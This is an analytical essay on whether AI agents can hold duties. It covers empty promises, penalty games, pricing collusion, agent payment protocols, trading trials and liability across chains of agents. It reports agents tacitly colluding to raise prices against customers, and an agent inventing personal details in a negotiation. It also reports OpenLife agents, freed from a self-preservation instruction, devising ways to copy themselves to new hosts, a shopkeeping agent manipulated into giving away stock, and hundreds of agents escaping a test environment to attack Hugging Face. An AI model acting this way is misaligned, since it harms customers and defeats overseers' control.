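The researchers distinguish three reasons why a promise can be empty. The agent may lack the ability, as when it offers to email a summary but cannot send email. It may not be running when the promise is due. Or the promise may depend on somebody else, as in "a colleague will call you back", when the agent has no way to ask a colleague. This last kind of promise breaks the rule from the formal models that an agent can commit only itself.

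Giving the small models a scheduler cut their failure rate to 14.8%, but a model could now promise a reminder and never use the scheduler to send it. The small models did this with 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler, and GPT-6.1 Sol did it with 1.2%.

Three fixes had different costs:

- **Stating the facts.** A short paragraph told the model that it ran only when the user wrote. Failures without tools fell to 25.0%, but with a scheduler they did not change.
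- **Giving firm instructions.** The model had to use the right tool at once or say that it couldn't help. Failures without tools fell by 41 percentage points. With a scheduler, however, the models refused more requests that they could have carried out, an increase of 8.8 points.
- **Checking each answer.** A second program looked for empty promises and had the model rewrite them. Failures without tools fell by 42.5 points, and with a scheduler unnecessary refusals rose by only 0.8 points.

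The 45.9% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. Just over half of the requests came from templates, which covered the subjects where models overpromise most. For requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, the failure rate was 26.2%. The automatic labels also tended to count too many failures. If every label that human reviewers disputed were a false alarm, the 45.9% would drop to 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the answers, including its own, so its 4.4% figure deserves some caution.

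If B promises clean rows by noon but has no way to get them cleaned, its company may still be legally obliged to deliver them, just as an airline that oversells a flight is committed to every passenger. B itself owes nothing in the functional sense, because no part of its software will ever act on the promise. A could find this out before noon only by knowing which tools B has.

### Whether a kept promise is evidence of a duty

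A record of kept promises shows at most that agents have duties in the functional sense. Broken promises don't show that agents have no duties, since people also break promises they had a duty to keep.

An agent's behaviour would be more telling if it changed with the facts that create or end a duty, such as who made the promise, who has called it off, and whether the other side has paid. In the experiment on release, the assistant's promise had the same wording every time, but the right response depended on who spoke later. An agent that got all of these cases right would show some of the control that List requires of a responsible agent.

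GPT-6.1 Sol came fairly close, with 81% of episodes correct, but only after it was given the rule in a paragraph of instructions. Needing those instructions shouldn't count heavily against it. A new office worker may also need to be told that the boss can't cancel Alice's booking, and nobody concludes from this that the worker can't have duties.

A bigger problem is that the agents' conduct changed so much with their instructions. In the supply contracts, the models often broke their word when told to maximise their own gain, and much less often when told not to. If a company can change how reliably its agents keep promises with one sentence, the duty seems to belong to the company, though this doesn't strictly follow. A salesman who cheats customers on his manager's orders still has a duty to be honest.

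An experimenter could also adapt the test of whether B would refuse to ship corrupt rows, and do so for the right reasons. In the new version, B's company would order it to keep A's $40 and send nothing. If B refused only when A had actually paid and had not released it from the sale, its refusals would depend on the payment that creates the duty and the release that ends it.

Even this would not show that B owed the rows to A rather than to A's firm, because in an ordinary sale delivering to A also serves the firm. The experimenter would have to separate the two, for instance by telling B that A no longer represented anyone and that no person would ever use the data. If B then kept the $40 without delivering, its earlier honesty had been for the sake of the people. If B still delivered, it might be recognising a claim that A holds. But it might also be following a rule learned from human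 writing, that sellers deliver what buyers have paid for, even though this buyer has nothing to lose.

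## Experiments on penalties, rules and collusion among agents

Agents that break promises when they gain from it might keep them if penalties outweighed the gain. Researchers have mostly tested this in games where a group does well if everyone contributes or shows restraint, but each member does better by leaving that to the others.

### Choosing a group that punishes

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven agents built on the same language model play 15 rounds of such a game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6 and shared it equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it put in. But if every agent put in all 20 of its tokens, each got back 32.

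Before contributing, each agent joined one of two groups. Members of the first group could see what the others had contributed, and could then pay one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. The second group had no penalties or rewards.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end |
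| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and all of them contributed less than the other models. One o1-mini agent explained that with nothing to enforce cooperation, giving nothing maximised its own payoff. The two kinds of model differed less consistently in their choice of group, since o3-mini at medium effort always chose the group with penalties and GPT-4o-mini often didn't. The researchers could afford only one run each for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, and all of these models are now old.

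It is also unclear how much the penalties affected cooperation. People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded, by 1.66 to 1. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. The agents chose their own group, so cooperative agents may simply have preferred the group with penalties. Assigning agents to groups at random would test whether the penalties or this preference explains the cooperation.

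The agents in this game had made no promises to one another. Their labels also changed every round, so an agent couldn't tell which members had failed to contribute in earlier rounds. The penalties could therefore support a general norm of contributing, but not a duty owed to a particular agent.

### Elected leaders and home-made laws

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, agents share a resource such as a fishery, which collapses if they take too much. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and the others failed mostly because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of what they took. Ruan and Zhang (2026) note in *AgentCity* that even the best models survived less than 54% of the time.

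Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim. In the main version, eight agents share a stock of up to 100 units for at most six rounds. The units they leave double on average, so each agent can safely take about six units from a full stock. Every round, four candidates propose a policy and the other four agents vote. Groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than leaderless groups and harvested 55.4% more in total.

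The winning policy was not binding. Each agent still chose its harvest in private. Only the leader saw the true figures immediately afterwards, and it was free to misreport them. So these groups improved without formal penalties.

But the election may not explain all of the improvement. The leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, whereas the candidates had assigned personalities, some of which put the group first. A few unselfish members would have left more of the resource even without an election. In one set of runs with GPT-4o, those with a permanent cooperative leader lasted 5.8 rounds, compared with 4.5 for those with elected leaders and 1.1 for those with a permanent competitive leader. Elections seem most useful for preventing a group from being stuck with a bad leader.

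In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote laws for their fishery as short computer programs and voted on them. A law could penalise overfishing, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the harshest version, fishing alone couldn't support all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws that expelled members, but voted them down. They did sometimes sacrifice one another or themselves, voicing ethical concerns throughout, and the researchers could steer how willing they were to do so.

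That reluctance may be admirable when the penalty is expulsion from a dying fishery. But a creditor who relied on a court of such agents couldn't be sure it would ever impose a severe penalty.

### Side-contracts that make cooperation pay

Two agents can also arrange penalties between themselves. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell studied contracts for agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. The contract moves some reward from one agent to another depending on what each does, but it doesn't force either agent to do anything.

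The first example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its payoffs fit two agents that swap data. Suppose checking a file before sending it costs the sender $1, and receiving an unchecked file costs the other agent $2. Under the contract, an agent that skips its check pays the other $1.50. If both skip, the payments cancel out.

| This agent | The other agent | This agent's loss without the contract | Its loss with the contract |
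|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | $1 | $1 |
| skips | checks | $0 | $1.50 |
| checks | skips | $3 | $1.50 |
| skips | skips | $2 | $2 |

Without the contract, an agent saves $1 by skipping the check, whatever the other agent does, so both skip and each loses $2. With the contract, an agent saves 50 cents by checking, whatever the other agent does, so both check and each loses $1. Any payment above $1, the cost of a check, would have the same effect. Both agents have reason to sign, because signing halves their losses.

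Christoffersen and colleagues proved a much more general result. If everyone can see what happens and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, self-interested agents maximise the group's total reward in every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats. The researchers also trained agents in simulated games, including one where an ambulance stuck behind slower cars could pay the cars to let it through. In nearly all of the more complex games, contracts with a suitable training method did at least as well as a single controller running all the agents.

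The proof assumes that one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. That agent can keep the entire gain and leave the others no better off than if they had refused. If two or more agents can make offers, the guarantee fails.

A contract could instead dictate what each agent must do. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) favours payments because required actions can be harder to specify and enforce. But a payment still depends on somebody noticing what happened, as the $40 deal illustrates. Suppose checking a file costs agent B $1, one file in 100 is corrupt, and B must pay $500 whenever a buyer receives a corrupt one. Skipping the check then costs B $5 per file on average, so B should check. A fund of $500 could be large enough to make B careful even though it wouldn't cover the firm's $900 loss. But if buyers noticed only one corrupt file in ten, skipping the check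 would cost B just 50 cents per file on average, and B would save money by never checking.

Christoffersen and colleagues point out that their agents can't "break" a contract, since the contract only changes their rewards. An agent that skips the check and pays $1.50 has done everything the contract asks. The payment is like a parking fee, not a fine for blocking a fire exit. Such a contract can make agents careful without giving them a duty to be careful.

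### A government for agents

Side-contracts need somebody to observe what happened and move the money. Ruan and Zhang propose a system of government that would do this for agents with different owners. It has three separate branches:

- **Agents make the rules.** They propose and vote on how to divide up a job, its budget and its deadlines. The result goes onto a public blockchain as a smart contract.
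- **Software carries them out.** It assigns the work, records it, checks the results and blocks anything the contract forbids.
- **People judge.** A panel of at least five can freeze an agent, order penalties and amend the founding rules, which agents can't change.

Every agent in this system has a registered human owner, who bears the penalties, for example by losing part of a deposit. If B delivered corrupt rows, B might be frozen, but its company would lose the money. So responsibility can stay with the human owners even in a society where agents write the laws. Ruan and Zhang expect this to keep the whole society in line with what people want, provided most owners act in good faith. They acknowledge that the design has no defence left if most agents turn hostile and the human panel also fails.

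They planned to test it with 200 agents over 200 rounds, and with up to 1,000 agents in a second experiment. When they published the design in April 2026, they had completed only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts. The pilots showed that the experiment was feasible, but not whether the government would work. Ruan's longer paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), adds a worked but untested case of a cross-border financial settlement. Both authors belong to a foundation whose version of this economy runs on its own digital token, so they have an interest in its success.

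### Sellers that cooperate against their customers

In a fishery, cooperation helps everyone who depends on the fish. Sellers can also cooperate, and then their customers pay for it.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models set prices for four competing firms over 200 rounds. Lee instructed each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. The models couldn't communicate, but they saw one another's past prices. Each unit cost 1.00 to supply. Ordinary competition would produce a price of 1.33, and a monopoly would charge 2.05. At the monopoly price, buyers pay 54% more than under competition, and the share who buy nothing rises from about 2% to 24%.

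A firm can earn more in a single round by undercutting the others. If three firms charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 in that round, while each of the others' profits falls to 0.08. Even so, markets of four Claude firms captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Gemini markets captured 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at or near its minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

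Mixing models in a market didn't reliably protect buyers. Only markets with one firm using each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and earned more. A court that punished whichever firm had raised the price would miss the firms that gained most.

An earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues suggests how agents sustain such prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the agents as keeping prices high while their rivals did and answering price cuts with cuts of their own. When Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into the agents' reasoning, later prices rose. The same kind of enforcement can save a fishery, but here it punishes the agent that offers customers a better deal.

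The way a company sets up its agents also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries and only occasionally updated the range of prices they drew from moved toward competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. A regulator who read only the agents' instructions could miss this difference.

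There are signs of similar effects outside the laboratory, though with older software. Lee cites a 2024 study in which Assad and colleagues examined German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

### Bans and fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether rules could stop this. (They cite a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues that found similar risks in auctions.) In their game, two firms can each make two products. The firms can divide the market, with each largely giving up one product so that the other can dominate it. The researchers ran the game 90 times under each of three arrangements, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs:

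| Arrangement | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% |
| Published rules with monitoring and penalties | 5.6% |

Under the third arrangement, a program watched what the firms produced. It first issued a warning, then fined firms 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspended them temporarily. Firms could earn their way back to good standing. The researchers reasoned that collusion stops paying once the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its cost, is at least as large as the extra profit. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra $300 and it has a one-in-two chance of being penalised, the penalty must cost it at least $600.

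The program penalised or warned firms in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so the agents didn't simply read the rules and comply. The program also sent notices every round explaining how to recover, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this advice from that of the fines. Another weakness is that the program looked for much the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents might learn to avoid those signs and collude in some other way, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

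The written ban did little on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. But in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to about $1.03 to $1.05, close to cost and below the normal competitive level. The two experiments used different games, so it's hard to say why one ban worked and the other didn't. A company that wants its agents to compete should tell them so, but a regulator would be unwise to accept that instruction as proof that they are competing.

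### What colluding agents owe one another

Lee's agents never promised one another anything. Collusion generally requires an agreement under competition law, and Bichler and colleagues avoid the word for the behaviour they observed because of its legal meaning. These experiments count against treating steady cooperation as evidence of a duty, because agents can behave as if they were keeping promises to one another when each is only avoiding a price war.

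Agents could also make an explicit agreement. Suppose B and two rival sellers promise one another never to sell their datasets for less than $60. A's firm then pays $20 more for the same rows. If B keeps its word, it gets a perfect score on any test that counts only kept promises, even though the agreement leaves every customer worse off.

On Gilbert's account, B might owe it to its rivals to keep the price up, just as her burglars owe it to each other to be on time. That wouldn't make it right, since this obligation could conflict with what B, or its company, owes to customers. But an agent designed to keep every promise until the party it promised releases it would be a dependable member of a cartel. The other sellers have no reason to release B, and A's firm has no standing to do so, because nobody promised it anything.

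Singh's formal model offers a solution, because it also lets the context group release a debtor. A marketplace could announce in advance that it releases every seller from any promise to fix prices. B could then sell at $40 without breaking a commitment, provided its designers had taught it to recognise a release that comes from the marketplace's rules rather than from the other sellers.

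## What trials and payment data show about agents trading

In the experiments on promises and penalties, nobody lost money or property when an agent broke a promise. A few trials have since let agents trade people's belongings, and public blockchains record millions of payments made by software.

### A classified market run by agents

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market for second-hand goods among staff in its San Francisco office, with agents doing all the trading (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Its language model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's chat system. The agents couldn't ask employees to approve a deal, and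 employees couldn't step in.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Only one was real, and Anthropic didn't tell participants which until they had answered a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that left an employee with the same model of snowboard he already owned.

Every agent in the real market and in one of the copies used Claude Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two copies, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger model did better on most measures:

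- People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals each.
- Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price in the four markets was $12.
- An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65. In another copy, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The price differences are statistically significant, but the agents chose which deals to make, so some of the gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on sales or prices.

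The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave the Opus deals an average of 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Nobody lost real money by having the weaker agent, because everyone had Opus in the real market. In a commercial market, though, a customer with a weak agent might never notice that she had paid too much. The other side's agent wouldn't have wronged her just by bargaining well, and any complaint she had would be against whoever supplied her own agent.

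### Who handed over the snowboard

People had to carry out the sales their agents agreed to. Employees brought in their things and swapped them, and Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent. It had promised the volunteers beforehand that they would get to make the exchanges their agents agreed on.

The trial therefore relied on a company's promise to its staff, and on colleagues honouring deals they had never approved. They had good reasons to honour them, since they had volunteered, most of the items were cheap, and a seller who kept the bike would have had to face the buyer at work. Only a trial among strangers could show whether people honour such deals when it is easier not to. The trial also couldn't show whether agents keep their promises, because no agent had anything to deliver.

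One agent made a purchase for itself after an employee, Mikaela, told it that it could spend under $5 on a gift. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which the seller brought in and Anthropic keeps in the office on Claude's behalf. This is about as close as the trial came to a debt owed to an agent. But Mikaela had authorised the gift from her own budget, so she could have complained if the seller had kept the balls, whereas it is hard to say what her agent would have lost.

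Another pair of agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. During the negotiation, one agent invented personal details, including a recent house move. The employees went ahead with the arrangement anyway. Inventing details about the bike's condition would have been more serious, because it could have made the sale voidable.

American law already recognises contracts that two programs make without human supervision, so Anthropic goes too far in saying that legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". The law is much less clear about what happens when an agent makes something up.

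### How an x402 payment works

In Project Deal, the organisers handled the money. Under the x402 protocol, software pays for itself. Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, written by the cryptocurrency company that introduced the protocol, describes the sequence. If agent A bought the $40 dataset this way, it would go as follows:

1. A asks B's server for the file.
2. The server replies with code 402, "payment required", and its payment terms.
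3. A's wallet signs an authorisation for $40, and A repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. B's server checks the payment. It can do this itself, but Coinbase recommends a facilitator, a service that verifies payments and submits them to the blockchain.
5. If the payment is valid, the server processes the request, and the facilitator sends the transfer to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
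6. The server delivers the file with the details of the payment.

A pays before it can see any rows, and the payment is final. Coinbase explains that there are no chargebacks, which protects sellers from fraudulent reversals but means buyers have to choose carefully whom they pay. A refund is a new transfer, which Coinbase leaves the seller to send. If B's software has no refund routine and nobody at B's company reads complaints, A can't recover the $40 through x402.

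The blockchain also records the payment but not the terms. In the formal notation, B is committed to deliver clean rows if A pays $40. Anyone can later check that A paid, but the servers exchange the request and the terms off the blockchain, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that this exchange leaves no record on it. A court would need somebody's logs to find out what B had promised about the rows.

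An add-on called x402r is designed to make payments reversible. A smart contract holds the money, the buyer has a set period to request a refund, and an arbiter can decide contested cases. A's firm could recover its $40 this way if A found the corruption in time, but not the other $860 of its loss, which was never in the smart contract.

### How much of the money comes from agents

TRM Labs, a company that traces blockchain payments, has tried to estimate how much of this activity involves agents. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, reports that known x402 facilitators had settled about $52.7 million on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025. The 198.9 million transactions averaged about 26 cents each.

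Much of it didn't look like trade. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, which left about half the money. But a simple script can also pay through x402, and its payments look the same on the blockchain as an agent's, so Hodge applied two tests to the remaining payers. The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller.

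| What the total includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Everything settled through known facilitators | $52.7 million |
| What remains after the three screens | $25.62 million |
| Apparently agentic, permissive test (7.5%) | about $1.92 million |
| Apparently agentic, strict test (0.6%) | about $154,000 |

Even the permissive figure, $1.92 million, is less than 4% of all the money settled. Spread over 16 months, it would come to about $120,000 a month. But Hodge also says agents have been moving roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict test much better.

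These estimates depend on Hodge's guess that an agent tries different services at different prices, while a script keeps paying the same price for the same thing. As Hodge acknowledges, the tests may miss agents that have only one job. They would probably miss the $40 deal too, since A's payments might average well over a dollar and B might have fewer than ten customers. A script that pays several sellers varying amounts could also be wrongly counted as an agent. Both tests classify only the payer, so even the strict figure includes purchases from ordinary web servers with no agent on the selling side.

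Hodge's article ends by calling for "agentic compliance", which is close to what TRM sells. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about how much monitoring the article recommends, but the estimate is so small that it is unlikely to have been chosen to alarm potential customers.

An academic study, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also found far less independent trade than the payment totals imply. It covered 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. The researchers classed 21.2% of the payments as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 63.8% passed between wallets with strong signs of a connection, such as a shared source of funds. The value of independent trade was between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money shown to have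 reached a service the researchers could name, while the higher one includes all the trade they couldn't show to be manufactured.

If the same company owns the paying wallet and the receiving wallet, the payment is like a bill from a company's print shop to its own marketing department, and nobody is owed anything. At least a fifth of the payments seem to be of this kind, and the share could be as high as 85%. Ling and colleagues stress, however, that linked wallets can have different owners. A platform that holds wallets for many customers would leave a similar trace.

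Other analysts are more optimistic. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company, which counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. The median wallet now makes its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis tracked received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests that developers are paying for continuing work rather than just trying the system out.

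That may well be true of some wallets, but an operator sending money between its own wallets would also fill them quickly and often. Inflating the count is also cheap. Ling and colleagues estimate that the blockchain fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, and the facilitators paid them, not the buyers. There is little sign of a boom among sellers either. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 offers that accepted payment on Base, but these shared only 811 distinct recipients, of which 249 had ever earned as much as $10.

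None of these totals covers every blockchain. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports a busy month on a network that TRM didn't count. The same doubts apply there, since the number of payments doesn't show who controls the wallets.

### Mastercard's service for payments between agents

On June 10, 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for very small and frequent payments that agents make to one another. It gives each agent a credential, enforces spending limits, and offers guaranteed settlement through cards, bank accounts and stablecoins. In Mastercard's hypothetical example, a logistics agent pays for freight, a loading bay and temperature data as a shipment moves along its route. More than 30 companies have signed up as early participants or supporters.

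If the network guaranteed the $40 payment, B's company wouldn't need to trust A or even know who was behind it. Brokers and clearing members have long done something similar for trading algorithms. But the guarantee would cover the price, not the quality of the data, so it wouldn't by itself help A's firm when the file turned out to be corrupt.

The launch shows that a major payments company thinks this trade is worth preparing for. It doesn't show that the trade exists on any scale, and the announcement gives no transaction figures. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, reports that Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, doesn't expect the service to bring in a lot of revenue next year. Lambert was also less certain about payments between machines than about people shopping through chatbots.

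### A contract for a logo

ClawBank and Shodai say that two incorporated agents have negotiated, signed and executed a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read. ClawBank provides agents with company registration, bank accounts and wallets, and Shodai makes software that tracks whether the parties to an agreement have met its milestones. Unchained reports that the agents settled the price, deadlines and terms of acceptance, signed through an ordinary e-signature service, and linked the document to a smart contract. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, says the agents' only goal was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. They chose to trade a logo, under a contract with one milestone.

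The article *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* dates the announcement to June 18, 2026, and says that both agents were ClawBank's and were incorporated in Ohio. So one company supplied both the buyer and the seller, and the account comes from businesses that sell the service. The contract was for a logo that no outside customer was waiting for. A more convincing trial would pair agents from unconnected firms in a deal that at least one firm needed.

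If the companies' account is accurate, agents can handle the negotiation and paperwork of a small contract. That doesn't show that the agents owed each other anything, because incorporating an agent means forming a company for it to run, and the company is the party to the contract. One question in the article is whether upgrading an agent's model between signature and delivery would change who the other party is. In law it presumably wouldn't, since the company stays the same. It is harder to say who would give evidence for such a company if the logo never arrived.

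### Agents that had to earn a living

The ClawBank agents had to make only one deal, while the six agents in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) had the harder task of paying for their own existence. They ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks and had memory, websites and social media accounts. Every call to a language model used up some of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out would "die". The fixed starting balance was $600.

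No agent earned enough to continue, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled and published. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' design and online sign-up checks designed for human users. On this evidence, the agent that Leibo and colleagues imagine, which outlives its owner and pays for its own servers, is still some way off, although newer models might do better.

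The agents were more successful at helping one another avoid bad deals. One agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs and warned the others. Another had used an access key from an unsolicited email before checking the sender. In response to such mistakes, the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact and checking results instead of relying on claims. They also devised a scheme in which agents vouch for one another's identity, and a procedure for moving a copy of an agent to another computer once the group agrees that the agent's host has failed.

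These arrangements resemble mutual duties more than anything in the payment data does, because each agent depends on the others to vouch for it honestly. But the researchers had removed a standard instruction against self-preservation and told the agents that they were "artificial life", so the researchers can't fully separate the agents' own initiative from the effects of this framing. They also don't report a case in which an agent refused to vouch for another and was held accountable for it.

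Other agents have traded mainly with people. In the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, journalists persuaded a shopkeeping agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Participants in Project Deal couldn't try this because they couldn't talk to one another's agents. A seller's agent that holds firm against another agent might still give away its stock to a persistent human customer.

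### The missing disputes

None of these trials and analyses describes a dispute between two deployed agents over a deal. This is little evidence of how often such deals go wrong, because hardly anyone would pursue a bad purchase that cost less than 10 cents, and a buyer using x402 cannot request a chargeback. Visa notes that when agents pay other agents in a chain, there is no settled way to undo a payment that went wrong.

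Disputes between agents over larger losses might also be hard to recognise. If A's firm wanted its $900, its lawyer would write to B's company about a corrupted file, perhaps without mentioning that two programs had made the deal.

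## Tracing responsibility through a chain of agents

B's company might answer that letter by blaming C. C's company might then say the file was already damaged when it arrived. Both could be sincere, because nobody at either company looked at the rows.

### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control or at least predict it, and that nobody can fully predict a machine that changes its own behaviour in use. Suppose C had worked out a new way of removing duplicates that scrambled the customers' postcodes. If neither its developer nor its company could have foreseen this, Matthias would say that neither deserves the blame.

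The "problem of many hands" arises when many people contribute to a harm and none stands out. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, writing about government officials. In the $40 deal, a developer built C, someone at C's company put it on sale, someone at B's company let B pick its own suppliers, and someone at A's company decided to use the data without looking at it. Each choice was small and might have seemed reasonable at the time.

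A common reply is that someone always chose to deploy the agent. B's company didn't have to let B hire strangers, and a company that knows it can't predict its agent can limit what the agent may do. A 2026 discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) discusses a similar point. According to Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, an agent's degree of autonomy can be a design choice, and that choice may widen the range of risks its makers ought to foresee.

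This reply is convincing about who should pay but less so about who is to blame, since a company can take every sensible precaution and still be unlucky.

Responsibility can be easy to trace even when many agents are involved. In July 2026, about 700 agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after escaping from an OpenAI test environment. The evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts. OpenAI was running all of them, so nobody had to work out what each agent did to know which company to ask. The $40 deal involves only three agents, but each acts for a different business.

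### Dividing the $900

A's firm has a contract with B's company but not with C's. To recover anything from C's company, A's firm would probably have to prove negligence, which means showing that C's company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that wasn't too remote.

Negligence is difficult to show when an agent harms an outsider. Rajah & Tann report that it is uncertain whether the provider of an agent system owes a duty to outsiders whom the agent affects. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs a stranger only money. Nobody has settled which safeguards are reasonable, and an agent's error may come from a mixture of its training, design and instructions.

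Suppose the firm overcomes these problems. The court finds C's company 60% at fault for corrupting the rows, B's company 30% at fault for not checking them, and A's firm 10% at fault for relying on them unseen. The firm bears $90 itself. How much of the other $810 it recovers depends on the rule:

| Situation | Each company pays only its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | A's firm collects $540 from C's company and $270 from B's | A's firm can collect all $810 from either company, which then recovers the other's share |
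| C's company is bankrupt | A's firm collects $270 and bears $630 | A's firm collects $810 from B's company, which pays $540 more than its share |

If each company pays only its own share, the court has to decide how much of the fault is each company's before A's firm can collect the right amounts. The court would need to know what state the file was in when B sent it to C, what B asked C to do, what C returned, and what checks either of them ran. A's firm took no part in these steps and may have no records of them.

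Under joint and several liability, the firm has to prove only that the company it sues was careless and that this carelessness helped cause the loss. B's log might be enough if it showed that the file arrived at 10:40 and went out a minute later, and if a simple check would have caught the error. The companies, which have the records, would argue afterwards in contribution proceedings over how much of the loss each should bear.

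B chose C and could have asked for a deposit or picked a safer supplier, whereas A may not have known that C existed. That seems a good reason to prefer joint liability here, even though it may look unfair for B's company to pay for a bankrupt company's mistake.

IMDA's working group also discussed strict liability for a defined set of businesses, which would compensate the victim first and split the cost later. Members disagreed about whether strict liability suits AI agents, since it might discourage companies from offering them and make users less careful. One compromise would limit it to high-risk uses, which probably wouldn't include a $40 dataset.

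### Passing the loss back by contract

The firm's simplest claim is still against B's company for breach of contract. If B's company pays the $900, it will want to recover the money from C's company, or perhaps from whoever supplied B's software.

Standard contract terms make that difficult. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) finds that technology suppliers commonly provide their software "as is", exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and cap their total liability at the fees the customer paid. They may promise to cover some third-party claims, usually only those about intellectual property. Some legal protections override such terms, and a large customer can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a buyer of off-the-shelf tools often can't.

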